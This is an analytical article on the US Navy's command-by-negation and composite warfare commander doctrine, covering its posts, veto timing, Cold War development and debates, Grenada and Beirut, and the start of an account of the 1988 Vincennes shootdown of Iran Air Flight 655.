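# Command by negation in the US Navy's composite warfare commander doctrine

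## Who commands what, and what the veto means

Command by negation is the US Navy's usual way of controlling a group of warships in battle. A senior officer gives a subordinate authority over one part of the fight. The subordinate acts without asking permission and reports what is happening, and the senior officer steps in only to forbid or change an action. The Navy uses this rule within composite warfare doctrine, which divides the defense of a force among officers by kind of threat. One officer handles aircraft and missiles for the whole force, another submarines, and another surface ships. The Pacific Fleet developed the doctrine in the later Cold War. The current public text is *Joint Maritime Operations* (2018), a Joint Chiefs of Staff manual for all the US armed services. The Joint Chiefs amended it in 2021 and still listed it in March 2025 on their chart of current publications, the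 *Joint Doctrine Hierarchy*.

The scheme addresses a problem that is easiest to see in a carrier strike group, which consists of an aircraft carrier, its air wing, and the cruisers, destroyers and submarines that escort it. Suppose within ten minutes the group's radar operators see several aircraft coming from the north, a destroyer's sonar team hears what may be a submarine 15 km from the carrier, and half a dozen fast boats leave a harbor to the east. The aircraft could be bombers or civil traffic. Somebody has to call them by radio, send fighters to look, and decide within minutes whether to shoot. Responding to the possible submarine requires helicopters with sonar, a change of course by the carrier, and perhaps hours of searching. The boats may belong to fishermen, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff warn that finding a surface vessel is often much easier than identifying it with enough certainty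 to attack.

An admiral who insisted on making all these decisions would soon fall behind. If each decision takes two minutes and a new one arrives every minute, the admiral is fifteen decisions behind after half an hour. The U.S. Naval War College's *Maritime Staff Reference Guide* (2025), a handbook for officers on fleet staffs, says that putting more units under one commander creates more options and combinations but also more decisions, which slows reactions. Dividing the work by type of threat helps because the threats develop at such different speeds. An officer who watches only the air can keep the whole air situation in mind without losing track of it whenever the sonar team calls.

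### The posts

The top commander is the officer in tactical command (OTC), who is either the senior officer present who is eligible to take command or an officer to whom that person has delegated tactical command. When one task group operates alone in its part of the ocean, its commander is the OTC. When several groups work together, the OTC is their common superior or an officer that superior picks. The OTC may delegate authority but, according to NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Maritime Operations* (2025), cannot delegate the OTC's responsibilities.

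The officer in tactical command (OTC) may appoint a composite warfare commander (CWC) or, in a small force, keep the role. When different people hold the two posts, Joint Chiefs of Staff doctrine roughly divides their work into defense and offense. The CWC directs operations that counter threats to the force. The OTC keeps close control of power projection, meaning strikes and landings against the shore, and of certain operations to secure a stretch of sea.

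The warfare commanders serve under the CWC, each with authority over one kind of warfare across the whole force. The manual lists five kinds: air and missile defense, antisubmarine warfare, surface warfare, strike warfare (attacks on targets ashore) and information operations. The air and missile defense commander, or AMDC, is traditionally the captain of a cruiser. In a carrier group, the surface warfare commander is normally the head of the destroyer squadron and usually works from the carrier. This commander stations and maneuvers the ships assigned to the surface fight, directs their engagements, and can launch the group's own aircraft against hostile vessels. When activity is low enough, one officer, the sea combat commander, can do both the surface and antisubmarine jobs.

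Functional group commanders have narrower and usually shorter tasks that draw on ships and aircraft assigned to more than one warfare commander. They may run operations such as ballistic missile defense, the boarding of suspect merchant ships, the screen of escorts around the carrier, or refueling and resupply at sea. If the CWC has authorized it, a functional group commander can start an action unprompted, as a warfare commander can.

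Coordinators manage resources that all the commanders need, such as helicopters, airspace, and the tactical picture, which is the shared display of tracked aircraft, ships and submarines that the commanders use to make decisions. A helicopter coordinator, for example, carries out the policy of the OTC or CWC and answers requests from the warfare commanders. According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, coordinators "execute tasking but do not initiate autonomous actions". Command by negation therefore has little to do with them, because it governs people who can act on their own and whose actions a superior might need to stop.

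The officer in tactical command can set up all, part or none of the composite warfare structure, depending on the force, its mission and what the enemy can do.

### One ship, several commanders

A modern destroyer carries antiaircraft missiles, a sonar, torpedoes, a gun, cruise missiles for targets ashore and usually one or two helicopters. Under composite warfare, different commanders can control different systems on the same ship. The air and missile defense commander (AMDC) may direct the antiaircraft missiles while the antisubmarine commander directs the sonar and the strike commander reserves the cruise missiles for a raid that night. A ballistic missile defense commander might also have a claim on the radar.

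Because a ship can only be in one place, the Joint Chiefs of Staff allow several commanders to control its different capabilities but permit only one to have tactical control of its movements. The U.S. Naval War College defines tactical control as authority limited to directing the movements and maneuvers that an assigned task requires. The one-commander rule matters when two commanders want a ship in different places. For example, the antisubmarine commander might want the destroyer to go slowly northward, away from noisy ships, to listen, while the AMDC wants it ten kilometers east of the carrier, between the carrier and the likely direction of a missile attack. Under NATO procedure, a commander who wants to move a ship under another officer's tactical control sends the request through that officer. If the two disagree, the OTC or the CWC decides.

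The senior officer therefore has two different jobs during a battle. One is to watch for actions that should not happen, and the other is to settle conflicts between subordinates who need the same ship, each for reasons they consider sound. The second job can take attention away from the first, and is likely to do so at the worst time, when every warfare commander is busy.

### Acting unless told not to

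The Joint Chiefs of Staff say that a subordinate who has been given a mission or function takes the required actions "without delay" and keeps the superior informed of the situation. The superior "retains the authority to deny any particular action". They explain that because ships are often far apart, commanders must plan a force's actions against the expected threat in advance and delegate some of the fighting. They also hold that the authority needed for a function comes with it, so a new AMDC does not have to ask whether the job includes the right to fire.

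Under this wording, the subordinate has a duty to act as well as permission, so an AMDC who waits for a comment from above while a missile approaches has failed at the job. The subordinate must also keep the superior informed *of the situation*, which falls short of a duty to announce each action before taking it. A warfare commander who fires first and reports a few seconds later therefore seems to be within the rule. The superior formally keeps the power to deny "any particular action" but cannot use it on an action already taken.

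According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, allied navies use "command by veto" to mean command by negation. An article from the Australian Army Research Centre instead gives "command by negation" as the term in allied publications and "command by veto" as the Royal Australian Navy's term, which writers there rarely define because every officer is supposed to know it. The article defines command by veto as delegation within defined limits, exercised for the sake of speed and *in the presence of* the officer who delegated. The American definition does not require that presence. The Australian definition describes a captain standing in a ship's operations room while a junior officer fights the ship. The captain hears each report, looks at the same screens, and can say no in a second. A warfare commander on a cruiser 50 km from the admiral is in a different position, even if the same phrase covers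 both.

The opposite default is command by approval, under which a subordinate may not act until the superior agrees. NATO describes a similar method, detailed control, in which information flows up the chain of command, orders flow down, and the commander "manages with a tight rein". It recommends detailed control where safety depends on exact procedure, as in controlling airspace, or where restrictive rules on the use of force call for close monitoring, but advises against it when time is short or communications are poor. NATO also doubts that any commander relies on a single method in practice, and thinks the choice depends mostly on the quality of the force and its commanders.

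The two defaults differ largely in what happens when the admiral doesn't respond. If the radio link between the AMDC and the admiral fails under command by approval, the ships can't get permission to fire, and a real attack gets through. Under command by negation, the AMDC carries on without a possible veto, and a mistaken attack on an airliner goes ahead. The same can happen if the admiral is busy or confused. Approval protects against wrong actions and negation against missing or late ones, so which is safer depends on how likely and how harmful each kind of error is. Negation is fairly clearly the better choice for a carrier under missile attack in an open war, but the choice is much less clear in a tense peacetime strait full of airliners.

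Command by negation removes the subordinate's wait for approval, but it is less clear how much of the admiral's attention it saves. To catch a bad decision, an admiral has to understand it, which takes about as long as it would if the decision needed approval. An admiral who spends less time on each decision than an approver would is also checking each one less well. The doctrine's designers accept this, relying on subordinates to be right most of the time and on limits the superior has set beforehand.

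### Limits set in advance

A senior officer exercises most control over a force before the first contact appears. The naval commander of a joint operation directs the ships through operation orders, standing instructions for each kind of warfare (operational tasking messages, or OPTASKs), and daily intentions messages, which tell everyone what the commander plans to do next. The staff normally update this guidance daily and can do so hourly. In an earlier edition of their maritime manual, the Joint Chiefs of Staff called the daily intentions message the primary means of directing operations at this level. A warfare commander who has read it should often be able to guess what the superior would veto.

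Pre-planned responses go further and attach a particular action to a particular event. In surface warfare, the Joint Chiefs of Staff tie them to areas drawn on the chart. A vital area surrounds each defended asset and extends at least as far as the distance from which the expected enemy can release a weapon. The defenders aim to deal with a threat before it enters this area. The larger classification, identification and engagement area surrounds the vital area. Here the defenders must identify and track every contact and be able to escort it, cover it or attack it. The goal is to decide what to do about each contact, and expressly not to destroy them all. The size of this larger area depends on the speed of the threat, the defenders' reaction time, the size of the vital area and the warfare commander's "desired decision time", so planners who want more time to decide must extend it. This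 may be impossible close to shore, where the group may have to work inside the enemy's weapon range from the start. For those waters, the Joint Chiefs advise preparing responses for contacts that first appear inside the vital area.

Higher command issues the rules of engagement, which state when and against whom a force may use its weapons. A ship's air defenses fall under the rules and fire control orders that the joint air commanders issue with the joint force commander's approval, so a carrier group's admiral cannot loosen those rules or orders at will. Engagement zones, blocks of airspace assigned to particular weapons, come with a statement of who has authority to fire inside them.

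Weapons status is the bluntest of these limits and the quickest to change. A commander sets it for a kind of weapon or a kind of target:

| Status | When a crew may fire |
|---|---|
| Weapons free | At any target it has not identified as friendly |
| Weapons tight | Only at targets it has positively identified as hostile |
| Weapons hold | Only in self-defense or on a formal order |

All three statuses operate within the rules of engagement. "Free" gives the warfare commander the most discretion, and an unidentified aircraft is a legitimate target unless it is shown to be friendly. Under "tight", an aircraft must be identified as hostile before it can be engaged. "Hold" in effect replaces command by negation with command by approval for that class of shots, except when a ship is itself under attack. An admiral who doubts that there will be time to veto single engagements can change the status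 from free to tight, which forbids all engagements of unidentified aircraft at once.

For less urgent actions, the Navy makes the veto explicit with a UNODIR ("unless otherwise directed") message, in which the sender states what he or she will do, and when, if no objection arrives. A captain might signal: unless otherwise directed, I will leave the screen at 1800 to investigate a contact to the south and will rejoin by midnight. An admiral who agrees need not reply. Unlike a bare duty to keep the superior informed, a UNODIR message guarantees that the report comes before the action. The sender has some power because he or she decides how long before, and a message sent at 1755 would follow the procedure but give the admiral only five minutes to object. However the message is worded, a captain who gets no reply cannot tell whether the admiral agreed, was asleep, or never received it.

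### The veto window

Whether a veto can work in a given case is a question about time. Four things have to happen before a superior can stop an action. A report has to reach the superior, who has to understand it and decide, and then the order to stop has to get back to whoever is about to act. Measured from the moment the subordinate settles on the action, the condition is

time to report + time to understand + time to decide + time to transmit < time until the action is irrevocable.

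The veto window is the time between the superior learning of an intended action and the last moment at which anyone can stop it. For a missile shot, that moment is usually the launch, or a few seconds later if the ship can still destroy its own missile in flight.

Suppose the group detects a bomber raid 400 km away, flying at 250 m/s, a little under the speed of sound. If the bombers release long-range missiles at 100 km, the defenders have 300,000 / 250 = 1,200 seconds, or 20 minutes, before the release. At an unhurried pace, the chain might take 30 seconds to report, a minute to understand, a minute to decide and 15 seconds to send the order. That is 165 seconds, about a seventh of the time available, so an admiral could ask for a second look at the aircraft, wait for the fighters' description, and still call off the engagement.

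A missile that skims the sea is a different problem because the curve of the earth hides it. Radar waves bend slightly downward in the atmosphere, and engineers allow for this by treating the earth as if its radius were a third larger than it is. On that footing the horizon of an antenna at height *h* lies at the square root of (2 × 4/3 × 6,371,000 × *h*) meters, which comes to 4.12 × √*h* kilometers with *h* in meters. A radar can see a target when their two horizons touch, so the greatest distance is

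4.12 × (√radar height + √target height).

For a radar 16 m above the water and a missile at 5 m, the radar horizon is 4.12 × (4 + 2.24), or about 26 km. At 300 m/s the missile covers that distance in about 86 seconds. At 800 m/s, more than twice the speed of sound, it takes about 32 seconds.

Those are best-case figures, because waves clutter the radar picture and a crew may not spot the missile the moment it clears the horizon. An interceptor averaging 800 m/s takes about 6 seconds to travel 5 km. To hit the missile no closer than that, the defenders must fire within about 63 seconds of first sight against the slower missile and about 20 seconds against the faster one. The unhurried chain of 165 seconds is too slow in both cases. A very quick chain, with 10 seconds each to report, understand and decide and 5 seconds to transmit, takes 35 seconds. That would barely allow a veto against the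 300 m/s missile, if the AMDC were willing to wait that long, and would not allow one against the 800 m/s missile.

The result depends heavily on where the radar is. For a radar in an aircraft at 7,600 m, about the height at which the Navy's early-warning planes fly, the same formula gives a range of roughly 370 km. The slower missile is then about 20 minutes away and the faster one nearly 8. Keeping such an aircraft in the air gives the defenders more warning and restores some of the admiral's ability to overrule them.

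All these numbers are upper limits on the time a superior has to veto. The threat's arrival sets how long a subordinate can wait, but subordinates are instructed to act without delay and not use up that time for the superior's convenience. An AMDC who is sure of the target may fire on the bombers in the second minute of a twenty-minute warning, which leaves the admiral only the time between the report and the launch, possibly none. Twenty minutes of warning gives the admiral a useful veto only if the AMDC reports early and the two have agreed, in the intentions message or by habit, which shots can wait.

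The same distinction between approving and vetoing exists for weapons that choose their own targets. A person is "in the loop" if the weapon cannot engage until that person approves, "on the loop" if the weapon selects and engages targets while the person supervises and can stop it, and "out of the loop" if the weapon selects and engages targets and nobody can step in. In the loop corresponds to command by approval and on the loop to command by negation, with a machine in the subordinate's place, as when a warship's Aegis air-defense system runs in an automatic mode. The supervisor needs no radio, so two of the four steps take almost no time, but the supervisor still has to understand and decide. Against the 800 m/s missile, the system must fire within 20 seconds, so a supervisor who needs 25 seconds to understand and decide cannot stop it and is to that extent out of the loop, regardless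 of what the regulations call the post.

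## How the Pacific Fleet developed the doctrine, 1970s to 1986

Until the mid-1970s, the US Navy relied on specialized forces, which spared its admirals from fighting several kinds of battle at once. From the late 1950s it deployed two kinds of carrier group. Attack carriers struck targets ashore, while antisubmarine carriers, which had different aircraft and their own group commander, hunted submarines. Both also had to defend themselves against aircraft and ships, but this was a secondary task. The amphibious ships that landed Marines generally operated separately from both.

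The antisubmarine carriers and their group commanders disappeared in the early 1970s. Admiral James Holloway, Chief of Naval Operations from 1974 to 1978, reorganized the fleet around the mixed carrier battle group, in which one carrier and its escorts had to deal with every kind of threat. The Soviet Navy, the likely opponent, might attack with submarines, groups of surface warships and land-based bombers carrying antiship missiles, either together or one after another. A mixed group could defend against all three, but one admiral now had to direct all three fights without the specialist who used to run the antisubmarine one.

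Terry Pierce's *Warfighting and Disruptive Technologies* (2004), a history of military innovation, classes the battle group as a "sustaining" innovation, roughly an improvement on what a service already does. It classes the composite warfare commander as a "disruptive" one. On that reading, the change in how the Navy commanded its ships was a larger break with the past than the battle group was.

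### Landersman's idea

At first no senior officer directly ran the antisubmarine and surface fights. In *CWC Revisited*, a defense of the doctrine in the U.S. Naval Institute's magazine *Proceedings*, Captain P. J. Doerr (1986) recalled that group commanders after Vietnam concentrated on strikes ashore and informally left those fights to their flagship carrier. The carrier's captain was busy with flight operations, so in practice junior officers from the patrol-plane squadrons ran the antisubmarine work from one room aboard, and junior surface officers kept track of ships from another.

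For decades the officer in tactical command (OTC) had delegated antiair warfare for the whole force to a separate commander, call sign "Alfa Whiskey". In the late 1970s Captain Stuart Landersman extended that practice to antisubmarine and antisurface warfare. He commanded Destroyer Squadron 23, became the first head of the Tactical Training Group Pacific and was, by Doerr's account, the Pacific Fleet's leading expert on hunting submarines with surface ships. Harris's *CATF, CWC, and Amphibious Doctrine* (1991), a Navy commander's paper for the Army War College, dates the Navy's introduction of the composite warfare commander concept to the late 1970s and early 1980s and identifies its manual as Naval Warfare Publication 10-1.

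Doerr and Harris give different reasons for the scheme. According to Doerr, Landersman wanted senior, experienced officers in charge of each kind of warfare. Harris stresses survival against several threats at once with little time to react, and CNA, a research center that works for the Navy, likewise described the structure in 2001 as quick-reacting and survivable. The difference matters for the veto because an admiral who delegated for expertise may be overruling someone who understands the action better, while one who delegated for speed may be well qualified to object but too late.

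Antisurface warfare was the newest of the three jobs. Doerr describes a revival of interest in fighting other fleets, after a war that had left many officers thinking of strikes and landings as the only offensive work. Carrier squadrons improved their tactics for attacking ships, and the Navy bought many Harpoon antiship missiles, so somebody had to coordinate the ships' missiles with the carrier's aircraft. Planners at first had trouble distinguishing antisurface warfare, which means fighting enemy ships with whatever can reach them, from surface warfare, which means whatever surface ships do. Landersman's scheme needed a commander for antisurface warfare, who had to be able to send attack aircraft as well as destroyers.

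The Navy also had to rewrite its manuals. *The Quiet Revolution* (1986), an article by Commander George Galdorisi printed alongside Doerr's, describes an imagined squadron commander preparing for the antisubmarine job. His staff brings him a dozen manuals on classes of ship, half a dozen on aircraft, and a pile of memos and notes. The new series gave each warfare commander a single manual. The manuals were all organized in nearly the same way because a staff might run antisubmarine warfare one week and antisurface warfare the next.

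Galdorisi's second scene is a planning conference before a deployment. The antisubmarine and antisurface commanders quarrel over who will "own" the Spruance-class destroyers, which are good at both jobs. The electronic warfare commander wants to park vans on the flight deck of one of them, which would leave no room for its helicopter. The antiair commander has plans for a frigate that everyone else wants for its helicopters. The scene is comic, but Galdorisi expected naval readers to recognize it, and it shows how much time the admiral had to spend settling disputes under the scheme, even before any fighting.

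### Too much for one brain

Doerr envisioned a long war with the Soviet Union in the Norwegian Sea and the Northwest Pacific, involving several American carriers. He thought modern sensors and weapons reached so far that one composite warfare commander (CWC) would have to coordinate an area nearly the size of the Norwegian Sea. Weapon speeds would cut the time for decisions to "tens of minutes". He wrote that "no single brain" could keep detailed control under those conditions, however good the staff and computers. He also wanted the officer in tactical command (OTC) and the CWC to be different people. The OTC would be a fleet commander who handled outside support and landings, while the CWC, a subordinate, fought the carrier force.

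A force that detects a bomber raid 400 km away has about tens of minutes to respond, which is enough time for a veto. Doerr's argument therefore rests more on capacity than on speed. The admiral might have a few minutes for each decision, but there would be far too many decisions to make or check. Doerr expected the senior officers to make the large decisions and selectively monitor how subordinates carried them out.

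He also expected communications to change as the campaign went on. A fleet that transmits by radio or radar gives away its position, so ships would keep nearly silent on the way to the battle area and in the first engagements. Commanders would have to plan those engagements and write out the responses in full, so that each ship could carry them out without asking. Once both sides had found each other and begun to lose ships, the commanders would have to talk again to report losses, move ships between missions and plan the next fight.

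During the silent phase, the senior officer has almost no way to veto subordinates' actions and must rely on the written responses. If those responses don't cover a situation, the subordinate must guess, and the senior officer will learn of the guess afterward.

Doerr considered dividing command by type of ship, by area, or by some mixture, but preferred to divide it by kind of warfare because the forces fell into "reasonably neat packages". Cruisers, fighters and radar aircraft would handle air defense. Frigates, submarines and patrol planes would hunt submarines, and destroyers and attack aircraft would attack enemy ships. Most ships could do more than one job, but each had a specialty, and one commander could have first claim on the ship while the others borrowed it. A frigate towing a long sonar on the outer edge of the force could still report surface contacts, or fire a Harpoon when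 ordered, with little harm to its submarine hunting. Doerr admitted that sharing out ships would not be trivial, but he thought war plans supplied enough of them for much more single-mission work than peacetime exercises allowed.

### What the exercises could prove

Doerr's evidence that the doctrine worked is a single sentence, which says that Pacific Fleet exercises in 1981, 1983 and 1985 were good tests and validated it as far as the exercise reports could show. He gives no figures, so readers can't tell how many attacks got through, how often the senior officer used the veto, or how a force under another arrangement did in the same exercise. The reports presumably came from the same fleet that had produced the doctrine, and Doerr was hardly a detached reader of them. In 1981 he had taken command of a destroyer squadron and served mainly as an antisubmarine and composite warfare commander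 aboard the carrier *Midway*.

He also argued that most of the doctrine's apparent faults arose because the Navy had seldom tried it in realistic conditions. That may be so, but exercises too unrealistic to count against the doctrine probably could not show that it worked either. There was even less evidence from the Atlantic, where Doerr reports fewer multicarrier operations. He attributes this to the difficulty of moving battle groups between American and European commands and to allied navies' reservations about the doctrine.

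The doctrine never faced its real test, a war with the Soviet Navy. In *Composite Warfare and The Amphibians*, Gillespie, Lesher and colleagues (1992), three Marine captains and an Army captain, noted that it had never been used in war against a comparable enemy, though they knew of nobody who thought it fundamentally misguided.

### The destroyer captains' complaint

Landersman's command, Destroyer Squadron 23, had become famous in the Second World War as the "Little Beavers" for fighting as a team. Captain R. C. Powers (1984), then commanding Destroyer Squadron 17, borrowed the nickname for a *Proceedings* article lamenting what he saw as the Navy's loss of that teamwork, which he blamed partly on composite warfare doctrine. Squadrons had once trained, deployed and overhauled together. By the 1980s they were mostly administrative offices with a changing set of ships, and a Pacific commander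 might receive the ships for a deployment only about six months before it began. Powers acknowledged that too many commitments for too few ships explained much of this.

Powers conceded that the doctrine made better use of the carrier's aircraft, was excellent for planning, and delegated enough authority for quick reactions. It also put a "defensive citadel" around the carrier, as far out as communications were effective. But he objected that it made the destroyer squadron commander the manager of one kind of warfare, when that officer ought to have been leading ships in all of them. The doctrine tended to move the squadron commander onto the carrier, where Powers thought he did staff work. With most of the senior officers in one ship, the chain of command became more fragile, and the officer in tactical command (OTC) had nobody free to lead a detached group on the attack.

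The doctrine was partly intended to make a force more survivable, and CNA credits the design with this. Dividing authority helps a force survive the loss of a commander, but not if a single torpedo can put several warfare commanders out of action. Doerr's article mentions an alternate composite warfare commander, whom he would have placed in another carrier, but that works only in a force with more than one carrier.

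Powers returned to the subject in October 1985 with "Commanding the Offense", the article that prompted Doerr to write. Commander Christopher H. Johnson replied to it before Doerr did, in the U.S. Naval Institute's *Comment and Discussion* (1985). Johnson agreed with Powers that the Navy should delegate more, by giving independent work to pickets and small groups of ships. He asked whether Commander Clarence McClusky, who led dive bombers at the Battle of Midway in 1942, would have found the Japanese carriers if Admiral Raymond Spruance had tightly controlled his search.

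Johnson proposed dividing the fight by distance. Within 60 nautical miles of the center, he argued, ships and helicopters react urgently to threats and talk over short-range radio. Farther out, carrier aircraft make deliberate attacks, using satellite and long-range radio links. A commander responsible for all antisurface warfare must attend to both areas and might not control either. Johnson wanted an aviator on the carrier to run everything in the outer area. In the inner area, a surface officer in a cruiser or destroyer would run air defense, and the squadron commander, in a screening ship, would fight enemy submarines and surface ships.

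The plan suits an antisubmarine search better than an air raid. An aircraft flying at 250 m/s crosses 60 nautical miles, about 111 km, in under seven and a half minutes, so the outer commander would have to hand over the raid while it was under way. The functional scheme keeps one officer in charge of the raid from first detection to the last shot, and the admiral has one person to overrule. Doerr found the functional packages more sensible but did not discuss these reasons.

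Doerr answered most of the critics' other objections directly. He partly agreed with those who held that the scheme was too much organization for a small force. By Powers's count, a battle group of the time had one carrier, one cruiser, a squadron of four to six destroyers and frigates, and maybe a submarine. Many officers believed that any good admiral could handle such a force with his own staff. Doerr wrote that the Navy had worked out the details on groups of that size because large exercises were still years away, and that the result was often too much delegation as well as too much organization. He thought the scheme would be worthwhile in a force of several carriers, which would still usually need only one of each major warfare commander. For limited wars he recommended adapting it heavily, and he pointed out that a CWC may keep some functions instead of delegating them.

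He dismissed the charge that warfare commanders were really staff officers as mostly a matter of words and of the privileges of having one's own ship. He suspected that many opponents simply wanted to restore the squadron commander's old job of running the escort screen. Powers did want something like that, but in addition to the warfare job. He proposed that the squadron commander station the whole formation for the OTC and give his ships all but their most urgent orders.

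Doerr also rejected the criticism that delegation stifled initiative lower down, because each warfare commander in turn left much of the execution to individual ships. He denied that the doctrine kept ships within 20 miles of the carrier so that they could use ultra-high-frequency radio. Such radio travels in nearly straight lines, so two antennas 20 m above the water can reach each other over about 37 km, or 20 nautical miles. But every group Doerr had served in had spread over hundreds of miles, with communications plans designed for that distance.

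Doerr thought critics who called the doctrine defensive defined offense too narrowly. He argued that sinking the Japanese carriers at Midway was offensive, though it took place at sea against a fleet, and that killing Soviet submarines and bombers in the Norwegian Sea would be too. The Navy had also just added a strike warfare commander. Six years later, Gillespie and colleagues disagreed. They pointed out that the three original commanders all had "anti" in their titles, and argued that the strike post only diluted a scheme made for reacting to threats. The disagreement is partly about definitions, since shooting down a bomber 500 km away can be both a reaction and an attack. Powers made a more practical point. An independent squadron has no carrier aircraft to manage, has few enough ships that quick delegation is easy, and doesn't need a citadel, so it gains only one of the doctrine's four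 advantages.

The complaint has lasted. In 2022 Shafley, in *A New DESRON Staff*, was still calling the squadron staff's employment under the doctrine "unnecessarily narrow".

### Where the antisubmarine commander should sit

The antisubmarine commander rode in the carrier because of its equipment, though the doctrine did not require it. Most destroyers of the 1970s had poor command and communications facilities, while a carrier had a room fitted out for antisubmarine warfare and extra radio terminals for the many circuits that linked the force to shore-based patrol planes and to submarines. The crews of S-3 Vikings, the carrier's submarine-hunting jets, could come straight from the flight deck and tell the commander what they had found. He could also plan the next day or two of the search in person with the composite warfare commander and his staff.

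Several commanders stayed in their destroyers anyway. Doerr thought they were resisting change or enjoyed having a flagship. The commander of the Seventh Fleet, which operates in the western Pacific, eventually ruled that the antisubmarine commander would be in the carrier unless the fleet commander gave permission for another ship. Unlike command by negation, this rule required prior approval, but Doerr says that permission was fairly easy to get for a good reason.

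Powers wanted the squadron commander in a destroyer or frigate in most situations, and he believed an officer there could still do the warfare commander's job. His argument depended on the commander knowing the ships, since captains who had trained together could anticipate one another and needed few radio messages. Doerr's solution to radio silence was to document responses fully. A force probably needs both, but familiarity helps in situations the documents don't cover, and the Navy's schedules were making it rare.

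When the antisubmarine commander was aboard the carrier, the delegation came close to the Australian idea of command by veto, because the admiral was nearby and the commander could pick up on the admiral's doubts in conversation. This made the veto easy to use and perhaps also made the subordinate less independent, which is what Powers meant by staff work.

Doerr favored putting the antiair commander on a cruiser, provided that he had learned beforehand how to ask the carriers for fighters, tankers and radar aircraft, and had served with the carrier's operators long enough to build a rapport with them. The antiair commander, who had to decide fastest, was therefore the one most likely to be away from the admiral, while the antisubmarine commander, who might search for hours, sat close by. Each commander was placed where his information was best, and nobody in this exchange seems to have asked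 where the superior's veto would be most useful.

### Grenada and Beirut, 1983

When the Navy used the doctrine in combat in October 1983, it had difficulty with other American forces because amphibious landings had their own command rules, which dated from the Second World War. Under those rules, a fleet commander issues an *initiating directive*, which names a commander of the amphibious task force and defines an *amphibious objective area*. Inside that area the amphibious commander controls every friendly ship and aircraft, including those on loan from the carriers, so that no other commander can take away the guns supporting troops ashore.

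The planners of the Grenada invasion had only hours, and nobody issued the directive. Captain Carl Erie commanded the amphibious ships but never had tactical command of the ships providing gunfire. Harris, drawing on an account by the amphibious force's chief of staff, writes that their own commander could reassign them at any moment. Army and Marine forces also landed without a common commander. Gillespie and colleagues judged that the command relations succeeded "because they were never subjected to strain". Nobody attacked the carrier group, so its admiral had no reason to call the gunfire ships back, and the opposition ashore was weak enough that their departure would have mattered little.

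Erie's ships then went to Lebanon, where Marines were ashore at Beirut, and again there was no directive. Destroyers had to screen the fleet and also fire in support of the Marines, and as many as three moved in and out of firing positions in a day. In December 1983 Erie was ordered not to fire on enemy artillery without permission from the carrier force's antisurface warfare commander, who was in the cruiser *Ticonderoga*. Harris puts the cruiser 40 miles out to sea, and Gillespie and colleagues put it 11 miles from the amphibious area. The distance probably mattered less than the antisurface commander's lack of means to direct the fire. By Harris's account, the commander had no target lists or photographs, no center for coordinating gunfire, and no direct radio link to the spotters.

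In this case, officers who used command by negation among themselves required a neighboring commander to get approval before acting. The amphibious commander had the information but had to wait for a decision from an officer who had little basis for making it. According to Gillespie and colleagues, Erie resisted by authorizing the destroyers to fire when the Marines asked, and the fleet commander settled the dispute in Erie's favor.

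How far composite warfare was to blame is debatable. Pierce, in the Marine Corps Association's *MAGTF Warlords* (1991), wrote that the two operations shifted power from the amphibious commander to the composite warfare commander, and he attributed this to a deliberate decision not to set up an objective area. Harris gave a simpler explanation. Erie was a captain, the carrier commander was an admiral, and nobody wanted to put the admiral's ships under the captain. Gillespie and colleagues looked back to Leyte Gulf in 1944, thirty years before the Navy had composite warfare commanders. Admiral William Halsey took the covering fleet north after Japanese carriers and left a strait open behind him.

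In 1988 the Third Fleet proposed to end the confusion by making the amphibious commander one more warfare commander under the CWC. Amphibious officers objected, and so did a carrier group. One objection was that the officer in overall charge would be on a carrier, far from the beach. Another concerned command by negation. Harris argued that it suits a fight in which subordinates react quickly to separate threats better than it suits a landing, where the commander has to plan and coordinate landing sites, gunfire, air support and supplies in detail. He would have accepted a modified version of the Third Fleet's scheme for the smallest landings, where a captain commands and the carrier admiral has the only ships that can defend him. For anything larger he wanted an amphibious admiral in charge of everything inside the objective area.

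## Iran Air Flight 655, 1988: a superior who saw only the cruiser's report

On the morning of 3 July 1988 the US cruiser *Vincennes* fired two missiles at an airliner over the Strait of Hormuz and killed all 290 people aboard. The crew had mistaken Iran Air Flight 655, which was climbing out of Bandar Abbas, Iran, on its way to Dubai, for an Iranian F-14 fighter. About three minutes before the launch, the ship's air-defense officer told the admiral in command that the cruiser intended to shoot, and the admiral agreed. A second mistaken shootdown by a cruiser in charge of a force's air defense came in 2024, when USS *Gettysburg* fired on friendly aircraft.

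Outsiders can check almost nothing about Doerr's fleet exercises, but the computers aboard *Vincennes* recorded the airliner's position, height and transponder code throughout its flight. Rear Admiral William Fogarty investigated the shootdown for Central Command, the headquarters responsible for American operations in the region. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) contains his findings, which compare those recordings with the crew's testimony, along with reviews by two officers above him.

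### The posts in the Gulf

American warships had been escorting Kuwaiti tankers through the Persian Gulf since 1987, during the Iran-Iraq War. They operated under a composite warfare arrangement. Rear Admiral Anthony Less, commander of Joint Task Force Middle East, was the officer in tactical command (OTC), call sign "Golf Bravo". He and his staff worked aboard the *Coronado*, at a pier in Bahrain. The head of Destroyer Squadron 25, aboard a destroyer anchored nearby, was the surface warfare commander, "Golf Sierra". Less had made Captain Will Rogers III of *Vincennes* the antiair warfare commander, "Golf Whiskey", a post now called air and missile defense commander (AMDC). Based on the ships' positions, Rogers was roughly 540 km east of Less.

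Rogers was commanding his own ship and, by 06:51 Greenwich time, also had tactical control of two frigates, *Elmer Montgomery* and *Sides*. To handle the force-wide job, he seated his best air-defense officer, Lieutenant Commander Scott Lustig, next to him at the console meant for an embarked commander. Lustig advised him on air defense for both the ship and the force, and spoke to the admiral by radio.

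*Vincennes* and *Sides* shared a tactical picture over Link 11, a radio network through which ships' computers exchange data on the aircraft and ships they are tracking. Less had no usable real-time link. A radar plane was flying that morning, but it could not cover the whole Gulf and supplied no link data. Less therefore knew about the air battle only what the cruiser's crew told him by voice, and he could not check it.

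### Permission to fire on the gunboats

At 06:15 the crew of the cruiser's helicopter reported that Iranian gunboats had fired on them. Rogers went north at high speed, with *Montgomery* following. At 06:39, fifteen minutes before the launch, he asked Less and the surface commander, both in Bahrain, for permission to fire on the gunboats. Less told him to verify that they were not leaving, and Rogers's crew replied that the boats were closing. The surface commander gave permission at 06:41, and the guns opened fire at 06:43.

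Less's question was a good one, but he could ask only the ship that wanted to shoot, and its answer may have been wrong. Admiral William Crowe, a former Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told a congressional committee in 1992 that the boats turned toward *Vincennes* at 06:42, after the cruiser had received permission to fire. The U.S. Naval Institute's 1993 article *Vincennes Case Study* uses the cruiser's data to describe a chase in which the boats were heading for their own waters. Fogarty, however, recorded that the boats had closed to about four miles before the cruiser requested permission.

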